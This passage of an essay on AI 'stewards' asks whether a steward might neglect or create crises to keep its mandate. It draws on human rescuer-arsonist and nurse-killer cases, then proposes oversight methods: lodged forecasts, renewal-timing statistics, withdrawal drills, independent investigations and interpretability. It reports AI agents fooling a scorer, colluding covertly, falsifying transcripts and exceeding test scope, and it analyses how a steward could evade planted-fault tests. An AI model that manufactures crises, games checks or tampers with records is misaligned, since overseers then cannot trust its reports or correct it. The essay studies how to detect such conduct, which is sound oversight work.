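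If role-play explains these results, they are weak evidence that models have stable motives. But role-play would not make a steward safe, because news reports and ministry memos could lead it to act out a story just as a researcher's prompt does.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this directly by having an AI system run a simulated power grid for several terms. In each term, they would plant a slow fault that a routine check reveals and a small repair fixes. If the AI left the fault alone, the fault would cause a blackout, and the AI could then restore power while a simulated ministry watched. The AI would have enough crews and money for every repair, so it would never need to skip one to make another, and it would have an easy way to warn the ministry.

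The researchers would randomly assign each run a renewal rule and explain it to the steward at the start. In some runs a successful rescue would make renewal more likely, and in others renewal would depend on a coin toss. This design borrows the best feature of Lynch and colleagues' experiment with judges, which was to keep the facts fixed and change only the consequence.

Suppose the steward repaired 90% of the faults when a coin toss decided whether its mandate was renewed, but only 80% when rescues helped it win renewal. A steward that ranked slow faults too low would neglect them equally often under both rules, so the 10-point difference would measure how often it neglected faults to keep its mandate. If the researchers counted one fault per run, about 200 runs under each rule would give them a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that large.

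They could also vary what follows success. A fault-free grid could end the program in some runs and lead to new work in others. Powell's model would predict more neglect in the runs where success ends the program. They could also vary whether the steward's successor is a newer version of the same model or a rival's system. This would show whether the preferences in the two-role benchmark affect what a steward does as well as what it recommends.

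Su found no effect from describing incentives in a prompt, so finding no difference would mean little if the steward had only read about the renewal rule. The researchers should also train some stewards over many terms, with a reward for each term in office. In another version, they could not tell the stewards about the rule and fill each vacancy with a copy of a steward that had won renewal. If repairs became rarer with each generation, neglect would be spreading as on the ten regional grids.

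In a separate set of runs, people could play the ministry and make the renewal decisions. The results would show how much a rescue helps a steward win renewal, which was a guess in the earlier selection example.

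## How have human rescuers who made their own emergencies been caught?

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence on how to expose a guardian that makes its own emergencies comes from human cases. One of the men in the Boston spree confessed, so we can learn more about which signs gave people away, and which ones colleagues missed, from the cases of a Sicilian fire crew, a German nurse and a Californian arson investigator. Such cases probably overrepresent the careless, because rescuers who were never caught are missing from the record.

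### Three times as many call-outs

Volunteer firefighters at Santa Croce Camerina, in the Sicilian province of Ragusa, earned nothing for waiting at the station and, according to ANSA (2017), about 10 euros an hour on calls. One squad of 15 went out 120 times and another 40 times, according to *Operazione "Efesto"*, a 2017 statement by Italy's national police, the Polizia di Stato. Luck could hardly explain the difference, because a squad that averages 40 calls will seldom have more than 55. But a squad might have more calls because it works on hot afternoons, so the police needed other evidence.

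The investigators began in May 2015, after the provincial fire service told them about inconsistencies in the squad's report forms. Phone records showed that several of the men had called the emergency number themselves, some from their own mobile phones. They often reported stray animals, because such calls don't require water and the animal may be gone before anyone can check. Friends and relatives made other calls, and the forms repeatedly listed the same surnames, or one phone number under several names.

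The men also set fire to dumpsters and fields. Polizia di Stato's *Ragusa*, a second police account, describes how police put GPS trackers on the fire engines and the suspects' cars. The trackers placed the squad leader at the sites of fires a few minutes before the calls came in. Almost all the men admitted their part under questioning. Hidden microphones at the police station recorded them telling each other that the police knew about the fires.

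The scheme ran for about two years, from 2013 to 2015. Other volunteers noticed long before the police did. Some complained about the squad's extra work, and others wanted to join the squad.

The false calls were harder to expose than the fires because they left no physical evidence at the scene. They were detected only because the same names and numbers kept recurring. An AI steward that claimed to have prevented overloads that were never going to happen would be hard to expose for the same reason.

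### A nurse with a good reference

Niels Högel, a nurse at two hospitals in northern Germany, injected patients with drugs that disturbed their heartbeat and then tried to resuscitate them. In 2019 a court convicted him of 85 murders and found that he had wanted to look like a hero. Many of his patients survived, which must have helped him look like one.

By August 2001, resuscitations and deaths had risen at Högel's first hospital, in Oldenburg, and 58% of them had happened while he was on duty. His colleagues met to discuss the rise. Högel attended the meeting, and he later said he thought they had found him out. The hospital moved him to another department. According to DocCheck, a German medical website, the head physician there noticed another cluster of emergencies, with Högel always involved and pushing himself into the center.

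In September 2002 the hospital offered him a choice between a job moving patients around the building and resigning with three months' pay. He left with a reference that praised his conduct in a crisis. *Hundreds of bodies, one nurse* (Eddy, 2019) reported that officials had grown suspicious of the deaths on his shifts and had barred him from contact with patients, but the reference mentioned neither fact.

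At his next hospital, in Delmenhorst, 411 patients died during his employment, 321 of them during or just after his shifts, according to hospital records cited by Advisory Board (2019). A full-time nurse works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Even if "just after" meant the eight hours following each shift, the two together would have covered only about half the week, yet 78% of the deaths fell within that time.

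Staff also found four empty vials of Gilurytmal, a heart drug that no doctor had prescribed for anyone on the ward. Use of the drug rose sevenfold in Högel's time, according to a documentary script on Czech Radio's website, though the documentary seems to be the only source for that figure. His superiors took no effective action until 22 June 2005, when colleagues caught him tampering with a patient's syringe pump. The murder charges against him cover the period up to 24 June, two days later.

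By then Högel had been killing for more than five years, nearly four of them after the meeting in Oldenburg. In 2014 the Oldenburg hospital asked an outside specialist to review its own deaths, and the specialist found 12 suspicious ones in less than eight weeks, according to a statement by Klinikum Oldenburg (2014). Högel had apparently not used Gilurytmal there, so a check on that drug alone would have missed these deaths. The delay also destroyed evidence. Investigators exhumed 134 bodies, but many were too decomposed to test, and relatives had cremated another 101 patients from Delmenhorst.

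Prosecutors accused seven of Högel's former supervisors of keeping quiet to protect their hospitals' reputations, but a court acquitted them in 2022. Whatever their reasons, the Oldenburg hospital passed Högel on to another hospital. A ministry that suspected its AI steward and quietly let the contract lapse could likewise pass the danger on to the next region that hired it.

### The investigator of his own fires

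John Orr was the chief arson investigator in Glendale, near Los Angeles, and taught other investigators. In January 1987 someone set fire to shops along the road home from an arson investigators' conference in Fresno. In Bakersfield, part of a delay device made from a cigarette, matches, a rubber band and yellow paper survived with a fingerprint on it.

Marvin Casey, a Bakersfield fire captain, suspected that one of the 300 people at the conference was the arsonist. He narrowed the list to 55 who had traveled alone through Bakersfield, but his superiors ignored him. "I was an outcast," he recalls in the Forensic Files television documentary *Point of Origin*.

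In March 1989 similar fires broke out along the route to a second conference. Casey compared the two attendance lists and found about ten names on both, including Orr's. A federal expert compared the fingerprint with the prints of all of them and found no match, according to Crime Story. Because of this mistake, Orr went unidentified for two more years. In April 1991 a specialist on a new task force traced the lines of the print from an enlarged photograph, searched a Los Angeles database and found a match.

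Even then, the first explanation was that Orr had innocently handled the evidence. In A&E's *Why Did John Leonard Orr Become a Firebug?* (2025), a task force agent recalls the team being told, "Tell John Orr to stop handling evidence." Responders do leave traces at fires for honest reasons, but this fire was about 100 miles from Glendale, so Orr had no obvious reason to touch the evidence.

Agents arrested him that December, almost five years after the fire that left the print. In 1998 a jury also convicted him of murdering four people in a 1984 hardware store fire, his deadliest. Orr had insisted that the fire was arson, but other investigators had blamed faulty wiring, so a count of known arsons would have left it out. A civil jury had even accepted the electrical explanation, as the Los Angeles Times' *Arsonist Guilty of Murder* reports.

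Orr's job let him influence what people believed about his fires. He led the investigation of a 1990 brush fire that damaged or destroyed 67 homes in Glendale, and the 1998 jury found he had set it. A prosecutor told the jury that nobody else in authority had seen the device Orr claimed to have found where the fire began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trial Starts for Former Firefighter Accused in Blaze That Left 4 Dead*. An unnamed official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Manuscript Adds Fuel to the Fire in Murder Case* (1998) said Orr had also volunteered to help investigate the fires near the conferences.

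Orr often found devices where his colleagues had found nothing, and they took this for skill. It should have been a warning sign, although a good investigator would also find more devices than other people. Of the three cases, Orr's is the closest to an AI steward that causes blackouts and then writes the reports on them.

### Taking the carer away

When doctors suspect that a parent or other carer is inventing or causing a child's illness, one test is to keep the carer away, or under constant supervision, and see whether the symptoms stop.

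The British pediatrician Roy Meadow described an early example in 1977. A six-year-old girl kept having blood and bacteria in her urine, and no treatment helped. During a week in hospital, nurses collected or supervised 45 samples, all of them normal. The mother collected or was present for another 12, and all of those were grossly abnormal. This is strong evidence against the mother, because few diseases come and go several times in a few days depending on who is there.

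A single separation is much weaker evidence. Parents tend to bring a child to hospital when the illness is at its worst, so the child may well have improved anyway. A hospital stay also changes the child's food, medicines and surroundings. Symptoms that only the parent saw, such as fits at night, may seem to stop just because nobody is reporting them. The parent could have lied about them, or been frightened and misread something real. Continued illness doesn't clear the parent either, since a poison can do lasting damage.

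Högel's colleagues had an unplanned test of this kind when he called in sick for three weeks after the meeting in August 2001. Only two patients on the ward died in that time, fewer than before. With numbers this small, the drop could easily have been luck. A longer absence, or several short ones, would have been more informative. After Orr was caught, the number of fires in and around Glendale fell by 90%, according to Crescenta Valley Weekly's *Treasures of the Valley*. However, the column gives no counts or dates, and a wet year could also have reduced brush fires.

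Removing an AI steward to see whether the crises stop would catch only some of the guilty ones. If a steward had been causing blackouts by scheduling too few power stations, blackouts should become less frequent once it is removed. If it had neglected slow faults, those faults would keep growing after it left. If it had made the grid brittle, trouble would start when it left, and the test would make a guilty steward look indispensable.

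### One in 342 million

Lucia de Berk was a nurse at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. After a baby died there in September 2001, the hospital searched its past records for suspicious deaths and resuscitations. A court gave her a life sentence in 2003, partly because of a calculation that the chance of an innocent nurse being present at so many incidents was one in 342 million. An appeal court upheld the sentence in 2004 and said it had not relied on the calculation, but kept much of the same reasoning. Another court exonerated her in 2010, after she had spent more than six years in prison.

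Henk Elffers, the expert the first court consulted, used data from three wards where she had worked. For each ward, he asked how likely it was that her shifts would have at least as many incidents as they did if every shift were equally likely to have one.

| Ward | All shifts | Her shifts | All incidents | Incidents in her shifts | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 9 million |
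| Red Cross Hospital, first ward | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 73 |
| Red Cross Hospital, second ward | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 | 1 in 14 |

He multiplied the first chance by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because any of them might have had such bad luck. This gave about one in 335,000. He then multiplied the three chances together (1/335,000 × 1/73 × 1/14) and got about one in 342 million.

The last step, multiplying the probabilities together, was wrong because it makes anyone who changes jobs often enough look guilty. Suppose a nurse works on 20 wards and has an ordinary record on each, one that half of all nurses would match or exceed. Multiplying one half by itself 20 times gives about one in a million. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine such results, gives about one in 1.6 million for the original three numbers.

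Even that figure is far too extreme, because incidents don't fall evenly across shifts. One very sick child can have several crises in a week, and a nurse often works several days in a row. Some nurses also care for sicker patients, work more nights, or call for help sooner, which puts more incidents on record.

Worse, the data had no fixed definition of an incident, and the people who searched the records knew whom they suspected. They could regard a death as suspicious because de Berk had been there, and then count her presence as evidence against her. The Royal Statistical Society's 2022 report on suspected medical misconduct, *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, recommends that the people who classify the deaths not know who was on duty. It also urges investigators to consider other explanations for a cluster of deaths before they settle on a culprit.

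The report also warns against a common misreading of such figures. One in 342 million was meant to be the chance of this record if de Berk was innocent, not the chance that she was innocent given the record. To estimate the latter, a court has to compare how unlikely such a cluster of deaths is by coincidence with how rarely nurses murder their patients.

Richard Gill, who co-wrote the report, had campaigned for de Berk. He and Piet Groeneboom estimated that about one innocent nurse in 25 would have an experience like hers, or 400 in a country with 10,000 hospital nurses.

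Good responders attend many emergencies, so presence alone is weak evidence of guilt. Of the ten or so people on both of Casey's lists, all but one were presumably innocent. An AI steward that runs a whole grid is present at every blackout, so its presence is not evidence against it. Any statistical test of the steward's record has to compare that record with something else.

### What separated Högel from de Berk

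The duty rosters of Högel and de Berk looked alike, but the total deaths on their wards did not. A nurse who kills patients adds to the deaths on a ward, whereas an unlucky nurse is present for deaths that would have happened anyway. Deaths at Delmenhorst roughly doubled while Högel worked there. De Berk's ward in The Hague had seven deaths in the three years before she came and six in the three years she worked there. Totals can mislead too, since a ward may start taking sicker patients, and a large total can hide a few murders. But they are harder to distort than a list of incidents that somebody compiles after choosing a suspect.

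In the Ragusa case, too, the unusual rate helped the police work out where to look. The proof came from traces, such as the phone records in Ragusa and the drugs in the bodies of Högel's patients. A juror at Orr's first trial called the fingerprint "by far the most important evidence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arson Prober Convicted of Setting Fires* (1992). The jurors gave little weight to a novel Orr had written about a firefighter who sets fires.

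A trace is most convincing when it has no innocent explanation. Agents also found incendiary devices among Orr's belongings, but his lawyer said he used them for teaching, which was possible. Traces can also be misinterpreted. The Dutch courts treated the heart drug digoxin in a baby's body as proof of poisoning, but experts later concluded that it did not prove this.

*Systematic analysis of homicidal poisonings in Germany* found that the killers most often got the poison from the hospital where they worked, and that their wards used more drugs than doctors had ordered. Comparing drug stocks with prescriptions might therefore expose such a killer before anyone has a suspect. It also avoids the main error in the de Berk case, because it does not depend on who was on duty.

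Informants were usually the first to notice. The other volunteers in Ragusa, the staff in Oldenburg and Casey in Bakersfield all suspected something years before an arrest. A smaller tip also helped in Orr's case. He asked an assistant to the Glendale fire marshal to type a letter about his novel, and the assistant told the marshal, who told the task force.

De Berk's colleagues also suspected her, but they were wrong. Seeing somebody tamper with a syringe pump is much stronger evidence than noticing that the same nurse always seems to be around. Hospitals in Lower Saxony, the state where Högel worked, are now setting up anonymous reporting systems. These should bring in more warnings of both kinds, so somebody will have to check each one before it becomes an accusation.

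## How could overseers detect it in an AI steward?

In the human cases, colleagues were usually the first to notice. An AI steward may have no human colleagues close enough to its work, and its AI colleagues might be copies of it, so overseers would have to look for the pattern deliberately. Nobody seems to have tried this on an AI steward. Six methods seem worth trying. They draw on statistical reasoning, practice in other fields and investigations of AI systems that misbehaved in 2026. The numbers in the grid examples are invented.

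### Forecasts lodged in advance

A steward can only be guilty of strategic neglect if it foresaw the problem, so an overseer needs to know what it foresaw. The ministry could require the steward to send a monthly forecast to a third party, such as the national audit office. For each known fault, the steward would give the chance of an outage within a year, the cost of a repair and its recommendation. The audit office would hold the copy, so the steward could not revise these figures afterwards. A steward might forecast a 30% chance of an outage from a fault that would cost €50,000 to repair, but neither make the repair nor ask for it. If the fault then caused an outage, the steward would have to explain why it had not acted.

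Danielsson and Uthemann remark that crises are almost bound to surprise financial authorities, who would have taken precautions against any they saw coming. Likewise, an honest steward with enough crews repairs the faults it foresees, so most remaining outages should surprise it. An outage that the steward foresaw and that had a cheap remedy is therefore fairly strong evidence of neglect, though it doesn't show the reason for the neglect.

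A steward that knew about the audits could understate the risk of each fault. Suppose it gave each of 100 faults a 5% chance of causing an outage. If those estimates were accurate and the faults were independent, about five outages would follow, and 12 or more would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time. But the steward could also keep the average accurate by mixing five faults that it expects to cause outages with 95 that it knows are harmless, and giving all 100 a 5% chance.

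To catch this, the ministry could give a rival model the same data and compare the two models' forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an outage as 1 and no outage as 0. If the five faults caused outages, the steward would score 0.0475. A rival that had given those five a 40% chance and the others 2% would score 0.0184, so the warning signs must have been in the data. The steward might just be bad at forecasting outages, but that is less plausible if it forecasts demand extremely well.

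Lodged forecasts could also expose a steward that claims credit for preventing overloads that were never going to happen. The ministry could randomly pick 20 minor overloads that the steward had called 80% likely and withhold the remedy while crews stand by. If the forecasts are accurate, about 16 overloads should occur. If only three do, the steward has been exaggerating the danger.

The method does little against arson, because a steward would not announce a blackout it was planning. It also misses faults the steward avoided looking for, unless the rival model finds them.

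### Comparing crisis rates

A steward that causes or permits crises should have more of them than a good steward would in its place. To detect the excess, overseers need a baseline, and the obvious source is similar grids run by other operators.

Comparing stewards' records works reasonably well for small incidents. A grid with 100 incidents a month soon produces enough data, and if the ministry assigns stewards to regions at random, no steward can blame its record on being assigned the hardest regions.

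It works badly for the crises that matter most. A typical OECD country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. Suppose an AI steward of the financial system doubled that rate. Even this very harmful steward would have a 62% chance of getting through its first decade without a crisis, compared with 79% at the normal rate. An overseer would need around 400 years of data, such as ten years from each of forty countries, to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. This assumes that the overseer already knows the normal rate exactly.

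Pooling forty countries is difficult because the details of each crisis differ. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, the same weaknesses lie behind every financial crisis: heavy borrowing, a rush for safe assets under stress, and a system too opaque for banks to trust one another. But officials generally learn only afterwards which data they should have watched. In 2008 the important detail was how banks had packaged risky mortgages into complex securities. To make a fair comparison, an overseer has to match countries on whatever causes the crisis, which nobody knows beforehand. If the overseer chooses the countries after the crisis, that choice can make the steward look good or bad.

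A capable steward could improve its relative record by, for example, classifying outages as planned maintenance. It could also relieve its own lines by sending power through a neighboring region, which would move the overloads there and worsen the baseline. Danielsson and Uthemann cite Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. A crisis rate would be less informative once the steward's renewal depended on it.

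The comparison also fails if the other grids use the same model. If ten stewards all ranked slow faults too low, each one's record would look normal beside the others.

### Do crises cluster before renewals?

A steward that wants a crisis to influence a renewal has a reason to time it shortly before the decision. Overseers can check whether crises tend to occur just before renewal decisions without data from other grids.

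Suppose a steward's mandate comes up for renewal every year. In four years the grid has 12 crises, and seven of them fall in the three months before a renewal, which make up a quarter of the time. If the timing were random, the average would be three. The chance of seven or more is the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of

C(12, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(12 − k)

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k crises out of 12. The sum is 1.4%.

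This does not mean that the steward is 98.6% likely to be guilty. Suppose that one steward in 100 times its crises this way, and that a guilty one has a 50% chance of producing such a cluster. Among 1,000 stewards, 10 are guilty and about 5 of those have a cluster. Of the 990 innocent ones, about 14 have a cluster by luck. So only about 5 of the 19 suspicious stewards are guilty:

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0143) = 26%

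The result depends heavily on the assumed share of guilty stewards, and nobody knows what the real share would be. If it were one in ten, the same record would imply an 80% chance of guilt.

Even 26% is too high, because the calculation includes records of eight or more crises before renewals, which would be stronger evidence than the exactly seven the overseer saw. A guilty steward has a 50% chance of seven or more if each of its crises has a 54% chance of falling before a renewal. Such a steward is 19 times as likely as an innocent one to produce exactly seven, so the probability of guilt falls to 16%.

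Seasons can weaken the evidence much further. If renewals come at the end of winter, when demand is high, the three months before them might naturally have 40% of the year's crises. A cluster of seven or more would then occur by chance 16% of the time, and the first calculation would give a 3% probability of guilt. The ministry can avoid this problem by spreading renewals across the calendar. It should also decide in advance which months count as "before a renewal" and what counts as a crisis, because an overseer who chooses either after seeing the record can find a cluster almost anywhere, as the investigators of Lucia de Berk did.

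More data would help. If copies of one steward ran three regions and each region had this record, the 16% would rise to almost 99%. This assumes that the copies behave alike and the crises are independent, so a storm that hits all three regions should count as one crisis.

A steward that understood the test could spread its crises evenly over time. It would then get less credit for resolving them, since a minister is likely to remember last month's rescue better than one from two years ago. The test might therefore reduce the gain from arson even if it never exposed a steward. The test would do nothing about brittle design, which needs no crisis, and little about slow faults, whose timing the steward may not control.

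### Withdrawal drills

The most direct way to find out whether people can manage without a steward is a withdrawal drill, in which the ministry suspends the steward's role for a planned period and others do its work.

Software companies have long done something similar. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly shuts down its own servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In this practice, called chaos engineering, engineers predict how the system will cope with a failure, cause the failure in a small part of it, and stop if customers start to suffer. Hospitals also practice using paper records in case their computers fail.

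A ministry could start with a drill on paper, in which human crews write down what they would do while the steward keeps running the grid. Then it could take the steward off one region for six hours, and later for several days. The longer drills can reveal dependencies that a six-hour drill would miss, such as a weekly settings update that no one on the crews knows how to do. The crews also have to work without the steward's forecasts and corrected sensor readings, or they will still be relying on it. A proper drill replaces the estimate from staff lists in the residual supply index with a measurement.

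Drills should happen at random times. If the ministry promises one a month and none has happened by the 29th, the steward can predict that one is coming. It could then put the grid in unusually good order, which would hide the grid's dependence on it, or leave a fault that will cause trouble while it is away. A fixed 3.3% chance of a drill each day also gives about 12 a year, but the steward can't use the time since the last drill to predict the next one.

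The ministry also has to make sure that the steward is really suspended. In July 2026, OpenAI ran thousands of AI agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated through a shared store of software packages that nobody had intended for that use. A suspended steward with a forgotten connection could secretly help or hinder the crews, which would make the drill's results unreliable.

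Drills can be expensive, and occasionally they go very wrong. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 began during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the reactor's cooling pumps until the backup generators started. On the imaginary grid, 12 six-hour drills a year in one region might cost €3.2 million for extra crews and €0.3 million for less efficient operation. If each drill also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a €300 million blackout, that would add an expected €3.6 million a year, for a total of €7.1 million. In the earlier example of the backup control room, the expected cost of an unprepared withdrawal was €20 million a year. Reducing that by a little over a third would cover the cost of the drills, even if they revealed nothing about the steward.

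A failed drill shows that people depend on the steward, but not why. The steward may have built the grid so that no one else could run it, the ministry may have cut the crews against the steward's advice, or the steward may just be much better than people at a difficult job. The ministry can learn more by ordering the steward to remove each dependency the drill exposed and then running another drill. If a new and equally serious dependency turns up every time, the ministry should grow more suspicious, although large systems that nobody has sabotaged also tend to have more hidden dependencies than anyone expects.

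A successful drill doesn't clear the steward either. Crews may run a region well for six hours while a fault that the steward has neglected for three years keeps growing. Drills also can't easily replicate the separation test for a suspected parent by showing whether blackouts stop when the steward is away, because three days of drills a year are too few to expect any blackouts.

### Independent investigators

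After a blackout, the ministry could ask an independent team to find the root cause. METR's investigation shows that such work can help explain why AI agents acted as they did, though it is difficult. About 700 of the OpenAI agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

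If a steward or its developer chooses which records investigators see, the investigators may reach the wrong conclusion even if nobody lies to them. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, with access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit it added a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and METR revised its report substantially. For example, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name.

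The investigators could not read that much text, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents based on the same model had taken part in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A ministry should therefore investigate its steward with a model from another developer, which fits Danielsson and Uthemann's advice to use several vendors. A different model is less likely to collude with the steward, but it could still accept a plausible excuse.

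The investigators also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms and limited the inquiry to one week of an episode that lasted two months. METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Investigators of a steward would be in a stronger position with a right of access that neither the steward nor its developer could withdraw.

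Where possible, more than one party should investigate an incident. In a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. Anthropic published its own inquiry, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report. A developer knows its model best but has an interest in the result, so a second report lets readers check the developer's account.

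The best evidence of a steward's purpose would probably come from running it again. Investigators would give it the same data it had in the months before the blackout and change only the date its mandate was due for renewal. If it repaired the fault when renewal was four years away but left it alone when renewal was six months away, they could be fairly confident that the mandate had influenced the decision. This test requires access to the model. METR could not run the main model in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside experts be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

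Investigators can also ask the steward to judge the same case from different roles, an idea adapted from the two-role benchmark. They would give it the file on a blackout and ask whether the operator should have prevented the outage. In one version the steward is the operator, in another a rival is, and in a third the steward is an outsider unconnected to either. If it excuses itself but blames the rival on identical facts, its reports on its own blackouts deserve little trust.

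That would show bias, but an innocent steward may be biased too. A guilty steward could pass by excusing every operator equally, so some files should describe cases in which the ministry already knows the operator was negligent. The steward might also recognize its own blackout even if investigators changed the names and dates. The most useful cases are those where the right answer is debatable, since Migliarini and colleagues found that models favored themselves most when the two options were close.

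### Reasoning, internal activity and recognizing tests

Overseers could also read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but by December 2026 this was becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), said that GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text offer a partial substitute. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team now sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect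 a model's internal activity directly, because its written reasoning may reveal less and less.

Models also often suspect that they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used one of the translation tools on Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

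It is less clear how much test awareness changes what models do, and awareness that doesn't change a model's behavior causes no problem for overseers. In Anthropic's audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts showed internal signs of test awareness that a judge linked to a particular choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

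For a steward that would behave differently, what matters is how well it can tell tests from real work. Suppose the ministry sometimes plants a harmless fault on the grid to see whether the steward repairs it. The steward gains 1 from neglecting a real fault and loses 20 if it neglects a planted one. If t is the share of faults that are planted, neglect doesn't pay as long as

20t ≥ 1 − t

so planting about 5% of the faults is enough. Now suppose that the steward notices a clue that is present in 90% of real faults and only 10% of planted ones. When it sees the clue, the fault is much more likely to be real, and the ministry would have to plant 31% of all faults to keep neglect from paying. A steward doesn't have to be very good at recognizing tests to make them much more expensive.

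The ministry can respond by making planted faults look more like real ones, or by making real work look more like a test. If a steward also suspects a test 96% of the time during real work, that suspicion may keep it honest. Withdrawal drills have an advantage because they measure what people can do without the steward. Even if the steward knew a drill was under way, it couldn't make an untrained crew competent in time.

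### A steward that keeps the records

The dynamic is hardest to detect when the steward also writes the logs, the repair lists and the reports on what went wrong. John Orr had some of this control over the evidence when he investigated his own fires. A steward that ran a whole grid could have much more, since almost every measurement might pass through its software.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident tampered with their records. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, so they looked for ways to make the transcripts misrepresent what they had done. Roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were false in places. In every case it found, the tampering was a small trial and easy to spot. METR found no agent that had managed to change a log afterwards, but it could not rule this out, and it noted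 that good enough tampering might leave no sign in the transcript. In October 2026 it recommended treating the tools that record what AI systems do as security-critical infrastructure.

The search for clusters holds up best in this case, at least for large blackouts, because millions of people notice them and newspapers print the dates. Crews can see for themselves whether the lights stay on, so withdrawal drills also still work if the crews have instruments the steward can't alter.

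Forecasts lodged with the audit office are useful as long as the steward cannot access the office's copy and someone else records the outages. The auditors would also need a separate record of the steward's repairs, such as invoices or the crews' own notes. Comparisons with other grids are harder to rely on, because they work best for small incidents, which only the steward would have counted.

False logs do the most harm to root-cause investigations, because they can lead an honest investigator to the wrong cause, and rerunning the steward on false data would repeat the mistake. A role reversal could still show that the steward was biased, but not what happened on the grid. The model's internal activity remains useful if the developer records it on computers that the steward cannot reach. The developer would have to check carefully that the steward has no access, since the agents in the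 Hugging Face incident also got into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The ministry could restore several of these methods cheaply by collecting its own measurements. A recorder plugged into an ordinary wall socket can measure the grid's frequency and the local voltage. A few hundred of them in schools and town halls would document every outage nearby, and would probably also show the voltage in one region swinging a little further every spring. A rival model could use that record to forecast the blackout without the steward's data. Investigators would still need evidence from the steward itself to learn whether it had considered a repair and rejected it, and why.

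## What rules would leave a steward nothing to gain from a crisis?

A steward has no reason to hold back on resolving a crisis if it would lose no more by retiring after success than by being replaced. This condition follows from extending Powell's model. A ministry could try to meet it by changing what the steward wants, removing its say over when an emergency begins and ends, or changing the criteria for renewing its appointment. The research on what a steward wants consists of mathematics and tests on small AI systems. The rules about emergencies come from human constitutions. The rules about renewal rest mostly on untested reasoning, which the examples below illustrate with invented numbers.

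The most direct rule would be to pay the steward a pension after a successful repair. In the earlier grid example with a β of 0.99, the steward lost 1 per period if it succeeded and 0.2 if it was replaced. A pension of about 0.8 per period would make up the difference, so the steward would lose nothing by fixing the fault at once. If each unit of pension cost the ministry one unit, its total costs would be about 82, compared with 136 if it kept the steward on the old terms. But in Powell's model the ministry cannot commit to paying anything once the fault is gone, so the steward would have no reason to believe the offer unless a law prevented the ministry from withholding the pension. Nobody knows what an AI steward would accept as a pension, though a smaller permanent job, such as checking other systems' forecasts, might work.

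### A steward that doesn't mind losing its mandate

It would be easier to build a steward that doesn't care whether it keeps its mandate. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI that people can blow up if it misbehaves, and asked how to make it indifferent to the explosives so that it would have no reason to seize the detonator. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, developed the idea for an agent with a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or reports them, and makes sure people can still correct any new systems it builds.

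Their method pays the agent a bonus when people press the button. Applied to a steward's mandate, it would be:

bonus for losing the mandate = expected value if renewed − expected value if withdrawn

The designers calculate the values of renewal and withdrawal separately for each action the steward could take. Suppose the steward values renewal at 10 and withdrawal at 2, and the two are equally likely. Causing a blackout and fixing it would lower the value of renewal to 9 but raise its probability to 80%. Without the bonus, causing the blackout would raise the steward's expected value from 6 to 7.6. With the bonus, withdrawal is always worth as much as renewal, so the steward gets 10 if it leaves the grid alone and 9 if it causes the blackout.

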